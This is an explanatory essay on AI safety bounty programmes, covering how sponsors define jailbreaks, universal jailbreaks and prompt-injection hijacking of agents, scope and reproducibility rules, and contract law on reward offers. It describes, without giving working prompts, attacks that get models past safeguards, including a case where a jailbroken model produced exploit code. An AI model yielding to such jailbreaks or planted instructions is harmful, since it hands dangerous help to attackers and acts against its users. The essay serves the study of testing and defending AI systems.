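# Safe-harbour and scope terms in reward programmes for AI safety testing

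## What a model-safety bounty is and which rules govern it

A model-safety bounty is an offer of money, made publicly or by invitation, for showing that an AI model's safeguards fail. The sponsor is the company that makes the offer, and it usually controls the model under test. The tester is the outside person who tries to earn the reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a technique that gets past the safeguards on the company's Claude models. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a similar result from $25,000 to $50,000 in July.

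Model-safety bounties are based on bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders to report security holes, and they borrow much of their legal wording. Bug bounties are an imperfect template for testing models. Someone who finds a security hole in a website can usually prove it without creating anything illegal, but a model tester has to make the model produce output that, in some cases, is illegal for anyone to make or keep. The sponsor is also paying testers to do what it forbids its ordinary customers to do, so the wording of that exception matters a great deal.

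Offers of this kind are still uncommon. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, which tell outsiders how to report a flaw. About 40% of the companies paid for some kind of report, 36% had no reporting channel, and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and usage policies

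*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, defines a safeguard as a technical measure or process designed to prevent AI systems from causing harm. In a chatbot or image generator, the safeguard is often training the model to refuse certain requests. It can also be a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks the ones it flags. Anthropic's bounty concerns a system of classifiers.

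A jailbreak is a way round those measures that gets the model to give an answer it would normally withhold. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak reliably draws policy-violating answers from a model across many different prompts. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which announced an earlier bounty in August 2024, made this testable by defining a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The largest rewards go to universal jailbreaks because a person who has one can get the model to answer nearly anything.

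Which outputs a model should withhold depends on the company's usage policy, which lists acceptable and unacceptable uses. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note that these policies generally prohibit a range of outputs "beyond what is already illegal". They add that violating the usage policy also breaches the terms of service, which allows the company to close the user's account or take legal action.

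A usage policy covers both policy-barred and unlawful output. Policy-barred output, such as a gruesome horror picture, breaks the sponsor's rules but is legal to make and keep. Unlawful output is illegal to make, keep or share. Sexual images of children are the clearest example, and the factsheet on the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing them is a crime in the UK even when an AI model generated them. The model may refuse both kinds of request in the same words, so the tester can't tell from the refusal whether the output would be unlawful or only policy-barred.

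### How a bounty differs from other testing

A model-safety bounty pays for a different kind of failure from a security bug bounty. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes safety, which is whether an AI system works without causing significant harm, from security, which is the protection of the system and its data against unauthorised access or manipulation. A tester who reads another customer's conversations has found a security flaw, while one who gets dangerous biological advice from a chatbot through an ordinary account has found a safety failure without breaking into anything. OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty in March for problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, and Anthropic sends reports of ordinary software flaws to another channel.

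Some flaws concern both model safety and conventional security. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in, say, a web page or an email, and an AI agent follows it as if its own user had written it. The failure is in the model, but it can let an attacker steal data, as in a conventional hack. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection under its safety bounty and may move any report between its safety and security programmes.

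A paid red-team contract normally pays testers for their work whether or not they break the safeguards, whereas a bounty pays only for a result, so a tester can spend a month on it and earn nothing. The definition of success therefore matters much more in a bounty. Longpre and Kapoor's group trace the term "red team" to the security trade, where it means a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack. Under a red-team contract, the company chooses the testers and settles the terms with them beforehand. OpenAI, for example, has described the confidentiality and publication terms it agrees with outside assessors. The jailbreak bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI now look more like contracts, with applications and non-disclosure agreements, but how the money is earned is still the useful distinction.

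Unpaid independent researchers often lack permission to test. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. They use a definition of good-faith research that the US Department of Justice wrote for computer security, which covers testing carried out so as to avoid harm to individuals or the public, with results used primarily to promote security or safety. They extend it to cover drawing out behaviour that a usage policy normally disallows. Research can meet this definition with or without a bounty, and a bounty hunter's work may not meet it.

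Third parties also run contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. The organiser promises the money but does not control the models, so an entrant has to ask separately who has given permission to attack them.

### Why a model failure is hard to specify

Flaws in conventional software are fairly easy to prove because human programmers write the instructions and the same input normally gives the same result. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), OpenAI says that a reliable demonstration for its security bounty isolates the bug, shows when someone can exploit it and makes the impact plain. All three are harder to do with a jailbreak.

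A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. For agent hijacking, OpenAI therefore requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this far too high a burden, since a terrorist group would need only one success. A technique that works one time in ten falls well short of the 50% threshold, but a person who tries it twenty times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The objection is a stronger argument that unreliable techniques are dangerous than that sponsors should pay for them, because a sponsor that paid for every lapse would also pay for flukes that nobody could repeat or learn from. The essay does not settle where the threshold should fall between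 one success and half of all attempts.

Someone then has to decide whether an answer counts as a failure. This is harder than deciding whether a stranger could open a customer database, because a harmful answer can be vague, half wrong, or no better than what a search engine returns. Anthropic grades responses for detail and accuracy on an internal rubric and keeps the final judgement for itself. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition is sensible, but it ties failure to a standard that the company usually writes and can change, or, if the policy is implicit, has never written down.

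The other difficulty is fixing the problems that are reported. OpenAI's older security bounty terms excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Piao and colleagues found the same attitude across the industry. Only three of the eleven policies in their sample that mentioned jailbreaks treated them as eligible, while every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Companies' reasons for excluding AI reports in general included that the model was behaving as expected, that the report showed no measurable impact, and that the behaviour could not be reproduced reliably.

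Piao and colleagues also describe an opposing view, that AI flaws are not a special category. On this view, if a command leaks private data, that is a vulnerability, whatever the mechanism. This seems right for leaks and hijacked agents. It does not help much when the only problem is the content of a picture, because no security control has been bypassed and the only standard to judge the picture by is the wording of the policy.

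### Three layers of rules

The first rules a tester encounters are the sponsor's own terms, which include the bounty page, the usage policy, the terms of service, any non-disclosure agreement and the rules of the platform that hosts the programme, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. These terms should include a scope clause, which defines the systems, methods and results the programme covers. They may also include a safe-harbour clause, in which the sponsor promises not to sue, report or penalise a tester who keeps to stated conditions. The documents can contradict one another, since the usage policy may ban what the bounty invites, so a careful sponsor states which one takes precedence. In OpenAI's security bounty, the bounty policy takes precedence over other agreements. Sponsors enforce their terms mostly by withholding the reward or closing the tester's account.

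The second layer is contract law, which courts apply to decide whether the sponsor's offer is binding, what its terms mean, and whether the tester has met them. A bounty open to anyone resembles a unilateral contract, in which one side promises something in return for an act and the other accepts by doing it. The sponsor writes the terms, but its interpretation of them is not final in a dispute. A court might have to interpret even Anthropic's statement that it judges results by its "sole criteria and discretion".

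The third layer is criminal and regulatory law, which legislatures write and prosecutors and regulators enforce whether or not the sponsor wants them to. Whether accessing a computer system is an offence depends on authorisation, meaning permission from whoever controls the system. The company's consent makes no difference to some other offences, such as possessing forbidden images. Bounty terms often give little detail about the law. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the policies that did not mention AI contained a compliance requirement, and three quarters of those named no particular law, relying on phrases like "all applicable laws and regulations". Testers still have to work out what the law forbids.

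Following a bounty's terms does not protect a tester from criminal law, as a British example shows. In November 2025 the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explained that developers could not safety-test their models for child sexual abuse images, because creating and possessing such images was a crime. Developers testing their own systems needed no permission under any terms of service, but they still risked prosecution. An outside tester could likewise follow all of a bounty's rules, collect the reward and still have committed an offence. Submitting proof may add to the legal risk, since *FLARE-AI* (Longpre and colleagues) warns that even possessing or submitting documentary evidence of this material may be illegal. The 2026 Act now lets a minister permit certain organisations to do some of this testing, but a bounty sponsor cannot grant that permission.

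Legal testing can also fall outside a bounty's scope. A tester who coaxes a chatbot into rude language has probably broken no criminal law, but OpenAI's safety bounty excludes that result, so the tester will earn no reward.

### The £20,000 offer

Suppose that a company in England publishes this sentence on its website:

> £20,000 to anyone who makes our image model produce any image our policy bans.

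The company's usage policy bans some images that are legal to make and keep, such as some extreme gore, as well as illegal ones, including sexual images of children. The offer does not distinguish between them. It also does not specify a method or a standard of reproducibility, and it includes no promise of protection from legal action.

The sentence was presumably meant to let testers type requests into the company's public website. But its wording does not plainly rule out getting into the company's servers and switching off a filter to "make" the model produce a banned image. It is also not obvious that "any image" was meant to include unlawful ones.

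A bounty offer may leave unclear whether the company has to pay. Suppose one tester submits a gory picture and claims £20,000, and the company replies that the offer was publicity or that it covered only serious failures. Another tester makes an image that is a crime to possess and claims the same sum under the same sentence of the offer.

The company invited the attack but made no promise about lawsuits or closed accounts. It is unclear how much the invitation would protect the tester if the company changed its mind or a prosecutor looked into the case.

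## How programmes define permitted testing and a successful result

The £20,000 offer names a system ("our image model"), a result ("any image our policy bans") and a price. Real scope clauses also specify which account the tester must use, who may take part, which methods the sponsor allows, what proof it needs and which results it won't pay for. In the jailbreak bounties, the sponsor reveals the questions that the model has to answer only to testers it has admitted.

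### The system, the account and the people

The same model can have different safeguards in different products, so a model's name doesn't fully identify the target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the company's coding application, so getting the same answers from the model in ChatGPT would have been out of scope. Anthropic gives accepted testers a free model alias, a separate name for reaching the model. The alias reflects the model and classifiers live on Anthropic's most advanced release, so the target changes when Anthropic updates them. In an earlier round (Anthropic, 2025), testers attacked classifiers that had not yet been released, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

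The system a programme offers for testing limits which weaknesses a tester can find. In a jailbreak bounty, the tester usually faces the model and its classifiers together. A contracted assessor may get to test them separately. For the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio received versions of an OpenAI model with different safeguards switched off. With the classifiers disabled, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a bounty hunter attacking the finished product would probably have missed the early model's failure to refuse.

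The account a tester uses matters because their requests look just like those of a customer breaking the usage policy. Anthropic's testers must open their accounts with an email alias from HackerOne, which hosts the programme, and may use the free model alias only for authorised red-teaming. In its separate security bounty, Anthropic asks testers to put their HackerOne handle in a header on each request, which it says helps it investigate and confirm reports. OpenAI's bio bounty requires an existing ChatGPT account.

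Admission rules limit who can earn a reward. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked applicants for their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. By July 2026, OpenAI had shortened the form to name, affiliation and experience. Public contests admit people whom such an application process might reject. According to Kahn, the best performer in the original Gray Swan Arena, an online contest that opened in 2024, was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking models.

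### Permitted methods

The terms of most jailbreak programmes give little detail about permitted methods. Anthropic's page limits use of the model alias to "authorized red-teaming activities" but doesn't list them. This may be enough for someone typing into a chat window, since the only tool is the prompt.

Anthropic's security bounty, whose testers attack code and infrastructure, has much more detailed rules. Testers must not disrupt the systems, trick employees into giving up information, or attack anyone else's account. A tester who finds a flaw may exploit it only as far as needed to prove it exists, and must not keep any data. Rules like these would answer one question about the £20,000 offer, which is whether a tester could break into the servers and switch off a filter. A model-safety bounty can leave that question open if the sponsor assumes nobody would try.

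Testing an AI agent can affect people who never agreed to the test, because agents browse the web and use other companies' services. OpenAI requires testers who examine risks from MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, to follow any third parties' terms of service. Gray Swan runs its contests in simulated environments and requires a human participant to operate each agent. It bars anyone caught ignoring an agent that is doing things it shouldn't, whatever the result of the test.

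### What counts as success

To succeed under OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5, a tester had to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The clean-chat requirement ruled out results that relied on a long earlier conversation to make the model more willing to answer.

A test that requires a prompt to work on every question is harder to pass than it looks. If a prompt works on any one question 80% of the time, and the questions are independent, a single attempt would succeed on all five questions about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and on all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). OpenAI's 2025 bounty for GPT-5 used ten questions. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several different prompts, a prize that the 2026 terms dropped.

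Anthropic requires jailbreaks to be universal and to reveal highly specific harmful information about biological threats. It pays on a sliding scale, so a jailbreak that gets only a vague answer to every question may earn little. The boundary of "universal" is also unclear. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an eight-level contest with published prizes of $10,000 for passing every level with different jailbreaks and $20,000 for passing them all with one. HackerOne called one winning entry "borderline-universal", a category that the two prizes did not provide for.

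Success can also be measured by what a jailbreak enables an attacker to do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a dispute over this point. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It called the jailbreak minor. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is still fair to ask whether the safeguard's failure gave anyone a new ability.

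Anthropic then published a draft severity scale with its announcement of a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The Anthropic draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

- capability gain: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth: how many distinct offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
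- discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is informational. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored highly if it had got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, but one that gets the same answer today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This scoring is a sensible measure of danger but an awkward condition for payment, since the tester would have to know what every rival model and tool can do. The launch announcement did not give a reward amount.

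Other sponsors use the same idea more loosely. Google's scope table (2023) excluded harmful answers already available online. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information anyone could easily find with a search engine.

### Proof and the 50% rule

Testers have to convince the sponsor that their result is real. Anthropic rejects security bounty reports that aren't detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the problem, and pays only the first person to report it. SecurityWeek reported that the top reward in OpenAI's public safety bounty was $7,500, for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include clear recommended steps or mitigations.

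Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that the company's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a failure, even from a well-written report and a clear video. Closely related models respond differently, and later tuning can make a problem disappear and come back. When staff can't reproduce a failure, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the failure happens only once in a hundred attempts.

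OpenAI's announcement requires a hijack to work at least half the time, but it does not specify the number of trials or who runs them, both of which affect the outcome.

Suppose that a tester plants text on a web page and it hijacks an agent 30% of the time. The failure does not meet the rule. If OpenAI ran ten independent trials and required at least five successes, the probability of passing anyway would be

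P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.15.

About one in seven such failures would earn a reward by luck. The next table shows the chance of passing for different true rates and numbers of trials, with a pass mark of half the trials.

| True success rate | 10 trials | 20 trials | 50 trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 56% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 94% |

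More trials make it easier to tell a failure that occurs 30% of the time from one that occurs 60% of the time, but they don't help a tester whose hijack works exactly half the time. That tester satisfies the rule but would fail a ten-trial test 38% of the time and a fifty-trial test 44% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to four successes in ten would raise the tester's chance of passing to 83%, but a failure that occurs 30% of the time would then pass 35% of the time. A sponsor has to decide whether it is worse to reject a valid finding or accept an invalid one.

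The result also depends on who runs the trials. A tester whose hijack works 30% of the time and who runs five sets of ten trials has about a 56% chance of getting at least five successes in one or more sets, and could submit only a passing set. If OpenAI then runs ten new trials itself, the chance of passing is 15%, regardless of the tester's earlier results. A fair rule would fix the number of trials in advance, count only those trials, and specify the model version, since Google has found that problems can come and go.

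OpenAI seems to allow some exceptions. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes OpenAI's rules as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result is still high-impact and the researcher shows that it wasn't a fluke. This seems to conflict with the announcement, which says that the behaviour "must" reproduce half the time. The exception is the better rule, because an attack can fail more than half the time without being a fluke. The page in the example would hijack about 300 of every thousand agents that read it.

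### What "out of scope" can mean

An exclusion can mean that the sponsor won't pay for something or that the tester isn't allowed to do it, and sponsors often mix the two. Anthropic's security policy has a single list of findings "excluded from rewards". It includes missing security settings on cookies, which are harmless to look for, and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops working. Another part of the policy forbids those attacks, but a tester who read only the list wouldn't know that.

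The same ambiguity affects jailbreaks. Anthropic puts them out of scope in its security policy, yet asks people who find them to email the details to a separate address. It evidently wants the reports, although it does not promise in the policy to pay for them. OpenAI was clearer in an earlier version of its security bounty. It offered no money for reports about model behaviour and directed them to a feedback form, with a narrow exception under which it might reward academic research on model safety.

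Some exclusions are very specific. *Program Scope* lists the exclusions for 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in many companies' models. 0DIN doesn't accept jailbreaks of Claude models that only produce information about illicit substances. For Grok, it also excludes copyright violations. 0DIN gives no reasons, but it may receive too many such reports, or the companies may not consider them important.

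### Six programmes compared

| Programme | Who can take part | What earns a reward | Top reward | What earns nothing | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic's model-safety bounty | Accepted applicants under a non-disclosure agreement, using a dedicated model alias | A new universal jailbreak giving detailed answers to a private set of harmful biological questions | $35,000 | Jailbreaks revealing little harmful information; ordinary software flaws | March 2026 |
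| OpenAI's bio bounty | Accepted applicants under a non-disclosure agreement | A universal jailbreak that defeats a preset biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Partial wins, unless OpenAI chooses to pay | July 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Hijacked agents, other harmful agent actions, leaks of company secrets, ways round account controls | $7,500 | Jailbreaks; policy bypasses without demonstrable harm | March 2026 |
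| Google's AI reward programme | The public | Harmful actions by an AI product, leaks of users' data, theft of a model | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Policy-breaking content; invented facts | 2026 |
| 0DIN | The public | Jailbreaks and other flaws in listed models from many companies | $1,000 for a jailbreak; $15,000 for extracting a model's parameters | Some subjects, depending on the model | Mid-2026 or later |
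| Gray Swan Arena | The public, with separate private contests for vetted testers | Hijacking an agent with hidden instructions in a simulated environment | $300,000 in total prizes | Entries from people barred for ignoring a straying agent | October 2026 |

Rewards depend heavily on the kind of result. 0DIN pays at most $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards, while OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology. OpenAI offers more for some conventional security flaws. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that the company raised its reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November 2026.

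Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025, and it now offers up to $35,000. The 2024 programme covered cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current one covers only biology. Cyber jailbreaks now fall under a separate programme, which Anthropic launched for Fable 5.

OpenAI launched its first bio bounty in July 2025 for ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks online. Bounties for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 followed in September 2025 and April 2026. All three were short and had closing dates. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward. GPT-5.5 went out of scope on July 27, leaving only GPT-5.6 covered.

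The public terms do not make clear which model is the current target. OpenAI said that the programme would cover its frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", and that it would tell participating researchers about changes in scope. It has since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The wording suggests that the programme now covers them, but only admitted testers would know for certain.

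The Gray Swan contest had a fixed season, with new attack scenarios each week until November 2. Gray Swan's challenges for beginners continue between major competitions. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the model developer Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Google DeepMind was therefore funding public attacks on agents while Google's own programme still excluded jailbreaks.

### Why sponsors pay for jailbreaks in private

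For years, sponsors usually did not pay for jailbreaks. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that many bug bounties specifically excluded them, and that people broadly accepted that all deployed models were "jailbreakable to some extent". A sponsor that offered money for any jailbreak would be offering to pay for something it already knew existed.

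In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google excluded jailbreaks, Meta restricted its rewards to privacy and security flaws, and OpenAI had offered safety researchers early access to models without announcing any payment. It listed nothing for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. OpenAI's bio bounty started the same month.

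Google has explained in the most detail why it excludes jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so it's hard to say who has been harmed. It's also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first person to report a problem gets paid. And any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

In a private programme for universal jailbreaks, the sponsor chooses the questions in advance, so it doesn't have to decide afterwards whether a particular answer was harmful enough. Requiring one technique to work on all of them rules out most small tricks. Someone still has to judge whether each jailbreak duplicates an earlier one, but a few dozen vetted testers can't submit as many reports as the general public could. Anthropic said it kept its 2025 round invite-only so that it could give timely feedback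 on submissions.

Secrecy is also useful because a public list of biological questions would show attackers what the company was worried about, and would let a sponsor or tester do well on those questions without much effect on the general problem. The non-disclosure agreement bars a tester from publishing a working technique before the company has dealt with it, although Anthropic's agreement continues to cover jailbreaks after the company has resolved them.

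Agent hijacking fits a public programme better than jailbreaking does because it has a victim, which answers Google's first objection. It also resembles the security flaws that bounty staff already know how to assess. Some hijacks are as hard to fix as jailbreaks, so the better fit is partly institutional convenience.

*Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that Google also wants people to report hate speech and copyright-infringing output through the product's feedback channel, so that its safety teams can diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This explains the choice of channel but not why the reports are unpaid, since Google could pay for useful reports from either channel. In its first-year review, Google said it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, which would fund their work without promising payment for every result.

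Chema Alonso, a security researcher, welcomed Anthropic's cyber programme as a sign that companies now take jailbreaks seriously. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), he contrasted it with the ChatGPT bounty, which still excluded jailbreaks. The contrast holds for OpenAI's public programmes but leaves out its private bio bounty.

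### What narrow scopes leave unpaid

A tester can find a serious failure and still have no right to a reward. Only people admitted to Anthropic's programme can claim its $35,000 reward for a universal biological jailbreak. Even for them, obtaining detailed instructions for a chemical weapon does not count, because the programme's questions are about biological threats. At OpenAI, a tester whose prompt gets answers to four of the five biosafety questions may receive a partial award at the company's discretion.

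*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues against these limits in general. It says companies should pay for nearly any failure that could cause substantial harm, or at least for cases where an AI system gives substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks. It also objects to the entry requirements, and suggests letting people with no track record show their skills in a test environment without sensitive information.

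According to the essay, OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded only six reports since it started in July 2025, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, in the essay's view, is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. It could also be that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI reads its terms narrowly. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Knowing the number of submissions would help a great deal, because six rewards from ten reports would mean something very different from six from a thousand.

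Google's record gives some idea of what a wider scope might involve. In its first year of paying for reports of flaws in generative AI products, Google received over 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000. About one in six led a product team to make a change, which Google says is similar to the rate across all its bug bounties. The programme excluded jailbreaks, and the share of useful reports might fall if it admitted them, but these figures don't suggest that AI reports are less useful than others. Google also acknowledges that researchers have consistently asked for a wider scope.

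Sponsors have a good argument against paying for every failure. Someone has to read each report and try to reproduce it, and a tester can generate hundreds with another AI model. Anthropic's security bounty already reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI. A low threshold would also reward repeating minor variations of one trick. The essay suggests using a language model to grade submissions, which might reduce the work of reviewing them, but testers would then have a reason to write reports that fool the grader.

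The argument for secrecy is weaker once a company has fixed a problem. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's testers may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but need permission to say almost anything else. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. Google, by contrast, says of its own programme that "we buy bugs, not silence", though it asks researchers for time to fix a flaw before they disclose it.

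Sponsors could answer part of the criticism without paying for more findings. They could publish how many reports they received and rejected, with the reasons, and describe old failures in general terms. Prospective testers, who now have to take much of this on trust, would then have some idea of how a sponsor applies its rules.

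## When a reward offer binds the company and how its words are read

A tester who thinks a sponsor has wrongly refused a reward can recover the money only if the sponsor made an enforceable promise. The leading cases on reward offers concern a flu remedy, a fighter jet, a lawyer's boast on television and a challenge about election data. None involved AI, but the same questions come up in AI bounties.

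### How a reward offer becomes a contract

In a unilateral contract such as a public bounty, only the sponsor makes a promise, whereas in most contracts each side does. Nobody has to attempt the act that the sponsor will pay for.

The classic English decision is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, reported in 1893. The company sold a rubber ball that puffed out carbolic powder. It advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using the ball three times a day for two weeks, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank, "shewing our sincerity in the matter". Mrs Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza while still using it, and sued. All three judges, Lindley, Bowen and Smith, held that the company had to pay.

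The company argued that the advertisement was a "mere puff", or sales talk, and that nobody can make a contract with the whole world. The judges thought the bank deposit disproved the first argument. Lord Justice Bowen answered the second by explaining that the company had made its offer to everyone but had a contract only with the people who came forward and met the condition.

A contract also needs consideration, meaning that the person receiving the promise gives something in return. The judges found consideration in the trouble of using the ball for a fortnight and in the extra sales the company could expect from its use. A tester who spends weeks on a jailbreak and hands over the result would easily meet this requirement.

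The person claiming a reward must generally have known about the offer, which could matter to someone who finds a jailbreak by accident and hears about the bounty a week later. However, most bounties pay for a report as well as a discovery, and American law generally lets a person who learns of an offer after doing part of the work accept it by completing the rest. Submitting the report after reading the terms should therefore be enough.

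Mrs Carlill did not have to tell the company that she was starting to use the smoke ball. Bowen compared her to someone who sees a reward notice for a lost dog, who would not be expected to write to the owner before searching. A sponsor can still require testers to register or to use a particular form. Under section 60 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (reproduced in Davis (2017), *Contracts in United States Common Law*), a person accepting an offer must follow any place, time or manner of acceptance that it prescribes. A tester who posts a jailbreak on social media has not accepted an offer that requires submission through HackerOne.

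Under section 45 of the Restatement, an influential summary of American common law, a sponsor can no longer withdraw a reward offer from a person who has begun the act it invites. Beginning the act creates an "option contract" (American Law Institute, *Restatement (2d) 25, 45 and 87*), but the sponsor owes the reward only if the person completes the act on the offer's terms. Bowen described the smoke-ball offer as open until the company retracted it. Taken literally, that would let a sponsor cancel on the last day of a fourteen-day task, which section 45 prevents.

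Preparing to test a model does not count as beginning the test. Reading research papers or renting computers would be preparation, while sending test prompts to the target model looks like a beginning. A tester who has only prepared might rely on section 87, which can make an offer binding if the sponsor should have expected the offer to cause substantial action before acceptance. Davis explains that courts apply this rule mainly to construction bids, so it is a weak basis for such a claim.

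English law gives similar protection to someone who has started, although the authority is less settled. A sponsor that withdraws a public offer must also take reasonable steps to tell people. In a model answer from Oxford University Press, a man offers a prize for a long-distance cycle ride and then withdraws it through a UK newspaper, when the cyclists have probably left the country. According to the answer, the withdrawal is probably ineffective, and a rider who learned of it only after finishing can claim the prize. A bounty sponsor would have less excuse for poor notice, since it usually has an email address for every registered tester.

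### What a reasonable reader would understand

Courts use an objective test to decide whether a sponsor made an offer and what it meant, asking what a reasonable person would have understood from the sponsor's words and conduct. Davis's course materials give the example of a man who signs a contract to buy a flat, believing that he is only reserving it. The contract binds him under the objective test, though it would not under a subjective one.

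The test can also protect the company. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), reprinted in Mark's *Contracts Class Simulation* (2024), a Pepsi commercial showed merchandise that customers could get for points. It ended with a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet at his school and the caption "HARRIER FIGHTER 7,000,000 PEPSI POINTS". Customers could also buy points for ten cents each. John Leonard sent in an order form, fifteen original points and a cheque for $700,008.50, and demanded a jet worth about $23 million.

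Judge Kimba Wood ruled for Pepsi on three separate grounds:

- The commercial was an advertisement and not an offer. It left the details to a catalogue, which did not list the jet, and customers had to send in an order that Pepsi could accept or reject.
- No reasonable person would have taken the jet seriously.
- New York law required a signed written document for a sale of goods worth $500 or more, and there wasn't one.

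The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed for substantially the same reasons in a short opinion available on FindLaw. The first ground could help a bounty sponsor whose public announcement refers readers elsewhere for the actual terms. The third would rarely help, because a tester is not buying goods.

*Kolodziej v. Mason*, a 2014 opinion available on FindLaw, concerns a closer case. Cheney Mason was defending a man accused of four murders. The prosecution's timeline required the accused to get from a plane at Atlanta's airport to his hotel in 28 minutes. Mason told a television interviewer that this was impossible and that he would pay a million dollars to anyone who could do it. Dustin Kolodziej, a law student, saw an edited broadcast of the interview, filmed himself making the trip in time, and asked for the money.

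The trial court ruled against Kolodziej partly because he did not know about the unedited interview when he made the trip, so he could not have accepted any offer in it. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed on a different ground, that Mason made no offer in either version. It thought "a million dollars" was an obvious exaggeration, especially from a lawyer attacking the prosecution's case. Mason had set no money aside and was not promoting a product. He also left the terms vague, so Kolodziej had to choose where to start and finish. He started from a front-row seat in first class and ended at a motel that he believed was the accused man's old hotel.

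The £20,000 offer from the first section is much closer to *Carlill*. The company published it on its own website, the amount is believable, and the wording identifies the act that earns the reward. The offer includes no bank deposit, but a deposit is only one kind of evidence that an offer is serious. The company would probably fail if it argued that the offer was just publicity. It would also struggle to argue that it meant only serious failures, because the offer covers "any image our policy bans" and the policy bans the gory picture.

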